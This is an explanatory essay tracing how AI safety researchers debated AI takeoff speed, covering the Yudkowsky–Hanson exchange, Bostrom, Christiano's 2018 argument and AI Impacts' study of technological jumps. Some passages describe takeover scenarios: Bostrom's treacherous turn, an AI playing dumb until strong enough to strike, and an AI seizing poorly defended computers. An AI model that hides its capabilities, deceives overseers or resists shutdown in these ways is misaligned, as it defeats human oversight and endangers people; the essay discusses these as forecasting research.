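# How individual AI safety researchers explained their changing views on AI takeoff speed, 2017–2022

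## What were AI safety researchers disagreeing about when they argued over takeoff speed?

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level, or merely important to the economy, to far beyond human ability. They have argued about how that period will unfold since at least 2008. Some expect a discontinuous takeoff, often called "fast" or "hard", in which capability jumps well above what past trends would predict and weaker systems give little warning. Others expect a continuous takeoff ("slow", "soft" or "gradual"), in which powerful AI follows from earlier trends and weaker systems change the world before it arrives. Before 2017 the field's best-known writers expected a jump, but over the next five years the average researcher came to expect gradual growth.

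### Trend, time and lead

Arguments over takeoff speed covered three separate questions: whether AI progress would break from its past trend, how many years takeoff would last, and whether one project would end up far ahead of all the others. Researchers answered these in many combinations, which is one reason they so often argued past each other.

The usual definition of a break in the trend, or discontinuity, comes from Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts. In her definition, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If a measure has been rising by one point a year and a single new system adds thirty, the discontinuity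 is about thirty years. A continuous takeoff has no such leaps. The definition requires a judgment about which trend to extend, and Barnett admits this is difficult, since somebody who extrapolated the technological progress of the 1700s would have badly misjudged the 1800s.

Calling a takeoff continuous doesn't specify how long it will take. In the earlier post *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Barnett gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a kind of image-making program. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Progress over those four years was continuous. Each paper improved a little on the one before and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead.

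The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed in clock time. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a takeoff runs from roughly human-level AI to an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. It is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. A three-year takeoff is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom, but many later researchers would call it "slow" if it followed from earlier trends. Paul Christiano, who popularised that usage in 2018, defined slow takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles.

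One project can get far ahead without a break in any trend. Barnett points to the rifle, which improved slightly each decade and still gave the nations that could manufacture it a large advantage over those that could not. Conversely, AI could become far more capable than humanity without anyone dominating, if many different owners control the copies.

A "slow" takeoff may also arrive sooner than a "fast" one. If weaker systems can already write code and earn money that pays for more chips, superhuman AI should come sooner than in a world where it is equally hard to build but weaker systems are useless for research until the very end. Raemon (2024) makes this argument in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* and asks people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast". Tom Davidson reaches the same result with a model of AI progress in *What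 a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where general human-level AI comes earlier once he counts the intellectual work that weaker systems do.

Christiano had put the point in a heading, "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of sudden takeoff, thought the phrasing disingenuous. In a written discussion with Christiano (2021), he objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to be further from the present. Both can be right, because the argument from useful weak systems holds the difficulty of the problem fixed, whereas Yudkowsky was describing which beliefs people tend to hold together. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, agrees that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait before it starts.

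In the slow takeoff that Cotra describes, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. AI still improves AI in an accelerating loop, but the loop needs automated factories and supply chains as well as automated research. So a researcher who moved from "fast" to "slow" may have gone from expecting takeoff to last weeks to expecting it to last a few years, and may be no less worried.

### The 2008 debate

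The classic version of the disagreement is a long exchange of blog posts between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a sound effect for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everything around it. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

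Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff was recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each gain speeds the next. Humans have long improved technology without using it to redesign their own brains. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares this to spending the interest on a bond, and recursive self-improvement to reinvesting it. Without reinvestment, the total return grows linearly, y = mt. With reinvestment, the rate of growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). He did not expect AI to follow that exact curve, but he argued that a self-improving process should either stall, as improvements stop yielding further improvements, or grow explosively. Growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

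A commenter replied that the equation has no such threshold. It gives smooth exponential growth for any positive m, and without an estimate of m nobody can say whether the growth is fast. The commenter seems right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's case rested more on his sense that real self-improvement would be lumpy, and he declined to put numbers on it.

He had other sources of lumpiness in mind:

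- Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and share most of their DNA, yet only humans build a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky took this as a light suggestion (his word) that general intelligence has a critical threshold.
- An AI that was improving slowly could take over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the hardware made it only ten times better at improving itself, every later improvement would run on the larger base, and slow progress could tip into an explosion.
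- Computer chips ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Whoever discovered how to make such hardware think might see thought speed up abruptly.

He expected the real break once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

Hanson asked why any of this should happen inside one small team. He imagined UberTool, a company that plans to use its own tools to improve its tools in secret, until it can emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose group built tools for building better tools and in 1968 showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a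 large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

Hanson also expected fast change. As Barnett notes, he argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, and he expected software copies of human brains to bring that about. But he rejected the idea that one project would outrun the rest of the world. Gradualists of the later 2010s mostly did not share his expectations about brain copies, so "Hanson's side won" is a poor summary of what happened afterwards.

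### What Bostrom built on a jump

*Superintelligence* brought the idea of a rapid takeoff to a much wider audience. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He called the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance".

Bostrom argued that as AI nears human level, it attracts money and talent, so the effort put into improving it rises. The difficulty of improving it stays level or drops, since a capable AI can read the whole internet and its owners can buy more hardware. At some point, the system does most of the work of improving itself, which Bostrom called the crossover. From then on, the effort grows with the system's own ability. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

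In *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, Grace (2014) wrote that she did not think this argument held. Her main doubt was about the period before crossover, because a project must supply a very large share of its own inputs before its improvements speed up its progress much. If Google made its search 10% faster and its employees spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save only 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement would come barely any sooner. She also doubted that cheap hardware and unread text would still be available when AI reached human level, because its builders would already have used them.

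Bostrom argued for a rapid takeoff in one chapter, and much of his argument in later chapters depends on that premise.

Takeoff speed affects whether one project or AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all others. Bostrom found that leading technology projects had historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their rivals, according to Grace's notes on his next chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A project three months ahead would finish a week-long takeoff before its rival began, but the same lead would matter very little if takeoff lasted thirty years. In a dissenting note in the same post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

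A jump also leaves no room to learn from failures. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) explains to outsiders that a fast takeoff requires the theory of how to give an AI safe goals to be ready beforehand, with no trial and error, though whoever builds the first such AI has full control of it. In a slow takeoff, people can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, but no single actor controls the result. Alexander concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should work less on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on the capacity to steer governments and companies. Barnett suggests that failures under a continuous takeoff would look less like sudden world domination and more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista.

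Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a scenario in which an AI hides its aims and cooperates while it is weak, because its makers could still shut it down or modify it, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Such deception doesn't strictly require a jump in capability, but a jump makes it much harder to catch, because there are no slightly weaker systems whose clumsier attempts would reveal the danger and no AI monitors of nearly equal ability. Barnett relies on such monitors when he says that people could deal with treacherous systems as they arise.

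In Alexander's retelling of Yudkowsky's position, deception can make smooth progress look like a jump. If an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon, its best plan is to play dumb for a year. Observers would see a year without incident and then a catastrophe, even though the AI's IQ had kept growing at the same rate. A researcher could therefore accept continuous progress in AI and still fear having no warning.

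### What counts as a change of mind

In the cases that follow, a documented revision is a public statement in which a named researcher gives an earlier view, a later view and a reason for the change. All three are required. Grace's 2014 notes clearly show that she doubted a rapid takeoff before most of the field did, but she does not describe a change of view in them. And a researcher who switched from Bostrom's terms to Christiano's could appear to have moved from "moderate" to "slow" without changing any expectations.

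There are three kinds of evidence about how researchers' views changed. The strongest is a dated statement of what someone believed at the time, such as Grace's from October 2014, because hindsight cannot affect it. A later recollection is weaker. In 2024 Raemon wrote of having assumed "for a long time" that a slow takeoff meant one that takes longer on the calendar. There is no reason to doubt this, but readers have only Raemon's memory to go on. A report about other people is the weakest. In 2019 Barnett observed that few people had actively criticised foom in the past and that many now disagreed with it. He was in a position to notice this, but he would have seen the same shift whether the earlier believers had been persuaded or new sceptics had arrived.

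A single case can include evidence of different grades. People tend to write down a new view when they adopt it and reconstruct the old one from memory, so the evidence for the old view will often be weaker.

The hypothesis to test is that the average view moved because individual researchers changed their minds. The rival explanation, the compositional account, is that people joined the field, left it or gained prominence in it, while those already there kept their views.

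## What did Paul Christiano argue in 2018?

On 24 February 2018 Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Takeoff speeds*, the essay that researchers later cited most often when explaining why they had come to expect a gradual takeoff. He argued that AI would speed up the world economy enormously for some years before anyone built a system far beyond human ability. He also posted a short version on a forum, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, with a one-line answer to each argument for a jump. Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says *Takeoff speeds* revived some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. Christiano disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument.

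### A test that uses the world economy

Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He chose output because very powerful AI should make it grow much faster whatever else happens, and because he thought growth was a good indicator of other effects, including military advantage.

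An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose world output starts at 100 and grows a little faster each year:

| Year | Growth during the year | Output at the end of the year | Multiple of output four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 104 | |
| 2 | 8% | 112 | |
| 3 | 14% | 128 | |
| 4 | 20% | 154 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 28% | 197 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 40% | 275 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 60% | 441 | 3.44 |
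| 8 | 100% | 881 | 5.73 |

Output multiplies by about 2.45 over years three to six, so a four-year doubling is complete by the end of year six. The first one-year doubling starts in year eight. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though within eight years the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

Now suppose that output grows by 4% a year and then doubles in one year without accelerating first. Four years of 4% growth raise output by only 17%, so no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff is fast. Output does grow by a factor of 2.25 over the four years that include the jump, but that interval ends at the same time as the one-year doubling, and Christiano requires the four-year doubling to finish first. Without that requirement, every one-year doubling in a growing economy would count as a slow takeoff.

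Christiano expected AI good enough for 50% annual economic growth to come before AI good enough for 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades. He therefore expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive when "crazy stuff is already happening".

The test's main weakness is that it measures AI's effect on the economy, which may differ from what AI can do. If regulation and slow adoption keep AI out of most industries, AI could improve smoothly while output keeps growing at its usual rate. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky expects growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. Such a takeoff would fail the test even if every measure of AI ability stayed on trend.

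### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's core argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect on growth and military capabilities. If both are true, the world will already have changed radically by the time the incredibly intelligent AI appears.

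The first premise is hard to deny, but it leaves open how long before the final version the precursor appears. As Yudkowsky points out, the physicists who built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor in Chicago had an almost-critical pile about an hour earlier. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is much easier to doubt. A precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. As an example, Yudkowsky notes that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Christiano had already conceded in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to a pattern that he thought otherwise had a great historical record.

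Christiano expected AI to follow the pattern because he thought people would see general AI coming and invest heavily in it, rather than arrive at it as a side effect of other work. In the 2021 discussion, he explained that investment matters because it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little. DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, could put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had previously worked on, but no company could do the same in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research. This makes the second premise more plausible for AI than for cryptocurrency, provided that investors recognise what AI is worth while it is still weak.

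### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a sudden takeoff was Yudkowsky's old comparison between humans and chimpanzees. As Christiano put it, a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If tripling the brain and adjusting it slightly made humans so much better at technology, then tripling an AI's computing power and adjusting the AI slightly might make a similar difference. Christiano accepted that if the slightly worse AI that came before were like a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be very useful, and takeoff would probably be fast.

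Christiano replied that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favoured them for being good at it. The traits that help a chimpanzee survive are largely independent of the abilities that later gave humans their advantage. He wrote that it should therefore be unsurprising if simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Selection also works without foresight and mostly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge on to the next generation, even though a group whose members all do so can outcompete every other group.

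Christiano argued that whatever a process selects for tends to improve gradually, while everything else can change abruptly. Once evolution began to select for the skills behind technology, those skills improved abruptly. AI developers will select for usefulness from the start, so usefulness should rise smoothly. An AI at the chimpanzee stage of development would therefore be nothing like a chimpanzee. Christiano thought such an AI would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage if introduced to the world of 2018.

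Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives an analogy in the comments on a later critique. Suppose he studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for his research and learns it very quickly because of the mathematics he already knows. Graphs of his ability would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics. It would be odd to conclude that people can only learn algebra in a jump, since he hadn't been trying to learn it before.

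Christiano also put the point in terms of probability. Let p be the probability, before looking at human history, that natural selection would produce a leap in technological ability merely because it had been selecting for other things. The leap then had a probability of at least p even if intelligence improves smoothly, and at most 1 if intelligence is lumpy. Observing the leap can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is lumpy by at most 1/p. If p is one half, those odds can at most double.

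This reply removes evidence for a jump but adds none for smooth progress. Christiano concluded only that evolution provides little evidence about whether AI will improve continuously. A reader who expected a sudden takeoff because of the chimpanzee comparison had good reason to become less sure, but would need another argument to be confident that takeoff would be gradual.

#### Is there a cliff anyway?

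An early critic who writes as tristanm doubts, in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, that the reply weakens the argument even that much. tristanm pictures all possible designs for a mind as a landscape, where height stands for capability. Evolution can only take small steps across it, so if those steps produced a huge gain in capability, the landscape must contain a cliff, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time. A process that deliberately searches for the steepest way up should be more likely to find cliffs than one looking for something else. Yudkowsky argues similarly that adding relatively few genes to a chimpanzee opened up a huge range of new abilities, so designs with that property must exist.

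This seems right, but it shows only that a small change can produce a large gain in a mind like a chimpanzee's. AI developers won't start from the same position. If they have been selecting for usefulness all along, they may have made most of that gain before they reach a comparable level. That depends on whether the abilities that make humans powerful are useful in small amounts to a mind that is otherwise well below human level.

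#### Ngo's critique

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) focuses on that question. Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims and assigns each what he calls a very rough probability. He gives 50% to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue all the simple and powerful changes to their AIs.

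In the comments, Christiano explains that by "a simple change" he means something like what 100,000 years of moderate selection for the beginnings of culture could produce. Some readers had taken the first claim the opposite way, as support for a jump, reasoning that if a simple change can give a chimpanzee culture, one might also transform a neural network. Ngo thinks the claim helps Christiano's argument because it would mean that evolution missed an opportunity that people looking for it could have taken early.

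Chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, so why don't they have language or teaching? Ngo considers three explanations:

- Culture may be of little use until a species is close to human level in other ways (40%). Copying skills accurately has sharply rising returns. If each animal in a chain copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for about 10 copies on average. At 95% it lasts for about 20. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable.
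- Selection may not have favoured culture directly (45%). Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the listener needs some reason to trust what it hears. This is the explanation that fits Christiano's reply best. Ngo notes, though, that other kinds of cooperation got past similar obstacles by starting among relatives.
- Culture may be too complex for a less intelligent species to acquire (15%). Human infants learn language with remarkable ease, and that ability may have required a great deal of earlier selection for general intelligence.

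The first and third explanations count against Christiano's argument. If culture is useful only once a mind has other advanced abilities, then developers who select for usefulness will encounter the same sudden jump that evolution did, even if they choose the right target. However, the copying calculation supports this less than it appears to because, as a commenter on Ngo's post observed, it concerns a single skill. Some skills are much easier to pass on than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually.

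Ngo doubted the second claim because of the history of AI. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple neural networks. If an important idea goes unnoticed while computing power grows, it may produce a much bigger jump when somebody tries it. This depends on whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more computing power can replace a missing idea, so steady growth in hardware smooths progress. If they are complements, ideas are worth more when there is more hardware to apply them to, so the delay makes the jump bigger. Ngo suspected that ideas and computing power had moved from being substitutes towards being complements.

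He also doubted that developers select for usefulness. They train AI on whatever they can measure and hope that the result carries over to other tasks, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-3. This makes them more like evolution than Christiano allowed in his reply.

Shah answered that Ngo was wrong to ask how competent humans are compared with evolution. Even if humans were as bad at optimising as evolution, Shah would still expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. He asked whether Ngo thought a monkey born with a slight capacity for culture would have more children. If not, natural selection would not have favoured that capacity, and evolution's failure to develop it shows nothing about what AI developers would find.

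Biology might help settle this, but later writers interpret it differently. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution. He argues that animals lose most of what they learn when they die, because their genes don't carry it, and that human culture got around this limit. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that many species already pass acquired information or improvements to their young, through imitation, hormones or beaver dams. If doing so is that useful, it would be surprising for evolution to have missed a large and easy gain.

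The disagreement is clearest in a thought experiment from Ngo, in which people keep breeding the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than that of human ancestors, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like theirs. Because nobody can run the experiment, the chimpanzee comparison remains weak evidence for a sudden takeoff, though probably not worthless.

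### The other arguments for a jump

Christiano disputed a common argument for sudden takeoff, that general intelligence depends on a "secret sauce", a key insight without which AI works poorly and with which it works extremely well. He said that technologies had seldom progressed this way and that successful AI systems had owed relatively little to single insights. He asked people who believed the argument for their best historical examples. Yudkowsky offered several, including AlphaGo, nuclear fission and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than specialists expected. The weakest point in Christiano's reply is his choice of comparison. Comparing AI to industries in which many competitors make small improvements every year suggests smooth progress, but comparing it to the first aeroplane suggests much less smooth progress.

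A reader of the forum post suggested a more specific kind of insight, a fundamentally more efficient algorithm that suddenly makes typical cases of a problem run a hundred times faster. Christiano knew of no such example with significant economic impact. He said that even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff, and that his view would probably change a lot if such examples were common.

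An idea related to the secret sauce is a universality threshold, beyond which a system can keep learning until it can do anything. Christiano thought it was misleading to picture a weak AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks over time, and to expect an explosion when the handicap disappears. He argued that if universality is valuable, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be weak in other ways. He suspected that people could already build universal AIs in 2018, but that these would be too slow to be worth building.

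That is a plausible account of how universality arrives. But Christiano's argument also requires several years between the first universal AI and a vastly superhuman one, and an early start doesn't guarantee that gap. Yudkowsky asks why a developer with a weak universal system wouldn't immediately give it a hundred times more computing power. Such a system might also start with abilities that no early human had, such as writing code.

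Christiano also argues that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2008 that self-improvement would either stall or explode, compares it to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. After 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if that average is 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. A reactor that is "mediocre" by only a fifth of a percent therefore does almost nothing.

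Christiano gave a good answer to this in the 2021 discussion, not in the essay. He argued that AI doesn't have to sustain the loop alone, because human researchers are already improving AI. Total progress is the human contribution plus the AI contribution. If the AI contribution grows smoothly, AI will still be improving at roughly the pace people are used to when that contribution overtakes the human one. The first AI to double the speed of the whole field might lead to another doubling after six months, and the next after three. This is very fast, but it doesn't start suddenly from nothing. However, he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

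Another argument for fast takeoff is that a large model can go from useless to impressive during a single training run, which may last only days, so a superhuman system could appear without warning. Christiano replied that such a system should be compared with the best model somebody else could have trained a little earlier. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profitably raised half as much to train an AI that could merely transform it. They would have earned six months of what he called "absurd profits". This reply works only if half the money buys a large share of the capability, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also assumes that the earlier developers could control their system well enough to sell its services. Yudkowsky expects sensible developers to hold back a system that powerful,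 since failing to control it would be fatal.

Christiano argued more briefly that, between today's AI, which is slow to deploy, and a very powerful AI that might deploy itself immediately, there would be systems that take an intermediate time. This is reasonable for technical delays but less so for legal ones. Better translation software, for example, doesn't remove the other barriers to trade and migration.

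Christiano rejected the idea that several weak arguments for a jump might add up to a strong one. He argued that each factor is consistent with continuous change, so none of them counts against it. This reasoning is too quick, because evidence can be consistent with a hypothesis and still make it less likely. Yudkowsky complained that somebody could write the opposite essay, treating fast takeoff as the default and showing one by one that the arguments for slow takeoff might fail. The two essays would be equally good without Christiano's claim about the historical record, that people nearly always build a useful inferior version first. He asserted this more than he demonstrated it, and in the forum post he directed readers to AI Impacts, which had been collecting cases.

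## What did AI Impacts find about sudden jumps in technology?

Christiano referred readers to AI Impacts for the historical record, but in February 2018 AI Impacts had not finished collecting it. It did have a list of arguments for expecting a jump near human-level AI, with reasons for doubting each one. In April 2020, AI Impacts published a summary of its historical study, reporting that sudden jumps were more common than Katja Grace had thought, though still not very common.

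### The 2018 list of arguments

AI Impacts' list, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), appeared a day before Christiano's essay. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Grace announced the list in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), where she called the debate disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. If she was right, any widespread change in individual researchers' views came later.

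AI Impacts said that, in technology generally, jumps of more than ten years' progress were rare on measures people care about, and that it had verified about five. It then considered eleven arguments that AI is different and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

Christiano also answered some of these arguments. AI Impacts gave the same reply as he did to the argument about chimpanzees, and added that humans may owe their success more to sharing knowledge in groups than to individual intelligence. It replied to the argument about recursive self-improvement that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world. This is one of its weaker replies, since most feedback loops in the economy are much less direct than AI improving AI. AI Impacts said that a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its mind.

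Another argument is that once somebody has built an AGI, they can cheaply make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replied, it seems correctly, that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore make an existing jump bigger, but it's hard to see how it could cause one.

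The argument from uneven skills is harder to dismiss. An AI can't fully replace a human at a job until it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than humans at some parts. For example, when self-driving cars are safe enough for public roads, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly as the cars spread. AI Impacts replied that new technology usually assists human workers before it replaces them, as navigation software already does for drivers. It conceded that this doesn't work for every skill, because a computer can't give a human driver its speed.

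New technologies can also start high on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was forty feet wide, and nobody had to build a smaller one first. AI Impacts thought the first AGI was unlikely to start high on a measure that matters, because people would already have been pursuing anything important by other means. A sudden gain would then show up in some broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and broad measures rarely jump.

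Finally, steady technical progress might cross a threshold where its value leaps, as when slightly better boats can reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with a hypothetical case in which guns become a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build a gun that fast. Bullet speed might jump, but the guns would also sell for far more, so value for money would hardly change. This argument only works if people see the threshold coming, as Christiano assumed investors in AI would.

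Several of these replies use the same argument, that other technologies share the property in question but rarely jump, so the property can't be a strong reason to expect a jump from AI. The list therefore depends heavily on the claim that technologies rarely jump, which in 2018 was based on an unfinished search.

### How the historical study measured a jump

Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed suddenly. Sources included readers, friends and online searches for abrupt-looking graphs. According to Discover Magazine, AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

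The researchers then looked for measures with usable data. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, they could measure the pounds cleaned per worker per day or the cost of cleaning a given value of cotton. They dropped measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished, often for lack of data.

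According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers extended each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. A researcher decided which earlier period was relevant, and the past rate of progress was the average rate between the first and last points of that period.

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and a new invention adds 40 units at once. That is a jump of 20 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the last record is several years old, AI Impacts subtracts the time that has passed since then. If it was set five years before the invention, 10 of the 40 units were already expected, so the jump is 15 years. A century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress at once therefore doesn't count as a jump.

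AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* describes a real example of a sudden jump. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. From 1911 to 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, reaching 35 kelvin. In 1987, a ceramic called YBCO raised the record to 93 kelvin. This gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate, so making it in one year was a jump of about 140 years.

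AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was ten to a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it was at least a hundred years ahead. It also called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it. The 1986 superconductor record was 26 years ahead of trend, but Grace did not count it as robust because earlier progress had been uneven.

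### Ten clear jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page that the group kept updating as the work went on, reports 88 jumps of at least ten years across 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. One event can make several related measures jump, so the 14 came from only ten events:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
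| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
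| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Another 53 events produced jumps that were smaller or less clear. Some famous inventions produced no clear jump on the measures AI Impacts examined. Penicillin didn't make American deaths from syphilis fall abruptly, since the rate was already dropping and the previous drug worked quite well. Eli Whitney's cotton gin probably produced a moderate jump, but the data are poor, and American cotton production was growing fast before the gin was invented.

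Only two of the trends concerned AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend with only two years of earlier data. Grace (2020) acknowledges in *Discontinuous progress in history* that two cases aren't very many.

Grace expected the data to contain many small errors. She thought the list of clear events might change by one or two, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

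She also noticed that jumps tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After YBCO, for example, the temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

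Korzekwa (2022), who had worked on the historical study, writes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and that the technology then improves very quickly. Korzekwa did not check this rigorously. If AI follows this pattern, people will get a weak version first, as Christiano expected, but a much stronger one may soon follow.

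#### Which base rate?

The study gives several base rates for large, robust jumps. At least one occurred in 32% of the trends. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, and on average, 14% of a trend's total progress came in such jumps.

The 14% figure is more relevant to takeoff than the yearly figure, which makes jumps look almost negligible, because takeoff concerns one particular stretch of progress, in whatever year that happens. Grace reads the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large, robust jump. This is before any correction for how AI Impacts chose its cases.

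This is hard to reconcile with the "extremely low base rate" of the 2018 list, wording that AI Impacts kept when it updated the list in May 2020. Grace gave two reasons for her higher estimate. She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the researchers then found many jumps where they weren't particularly looking. Their more systematic method also found jumps that don't look remarkable, and she was less sure how much those mattered. Anyone who moved towards gradual takeoff in 2018 because AI Impacts said jumps were very rare was relying on a claim that its own study later weakened.

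### How far does this carry over to AI?

AI Impacts looked for jumps, so its figures are probably too high for technology in general. It says so and offers them only as a loose upper bound. The researchers also examined many trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those periods, which would make the figures too low, but the selection of cases probably has a larger effect.

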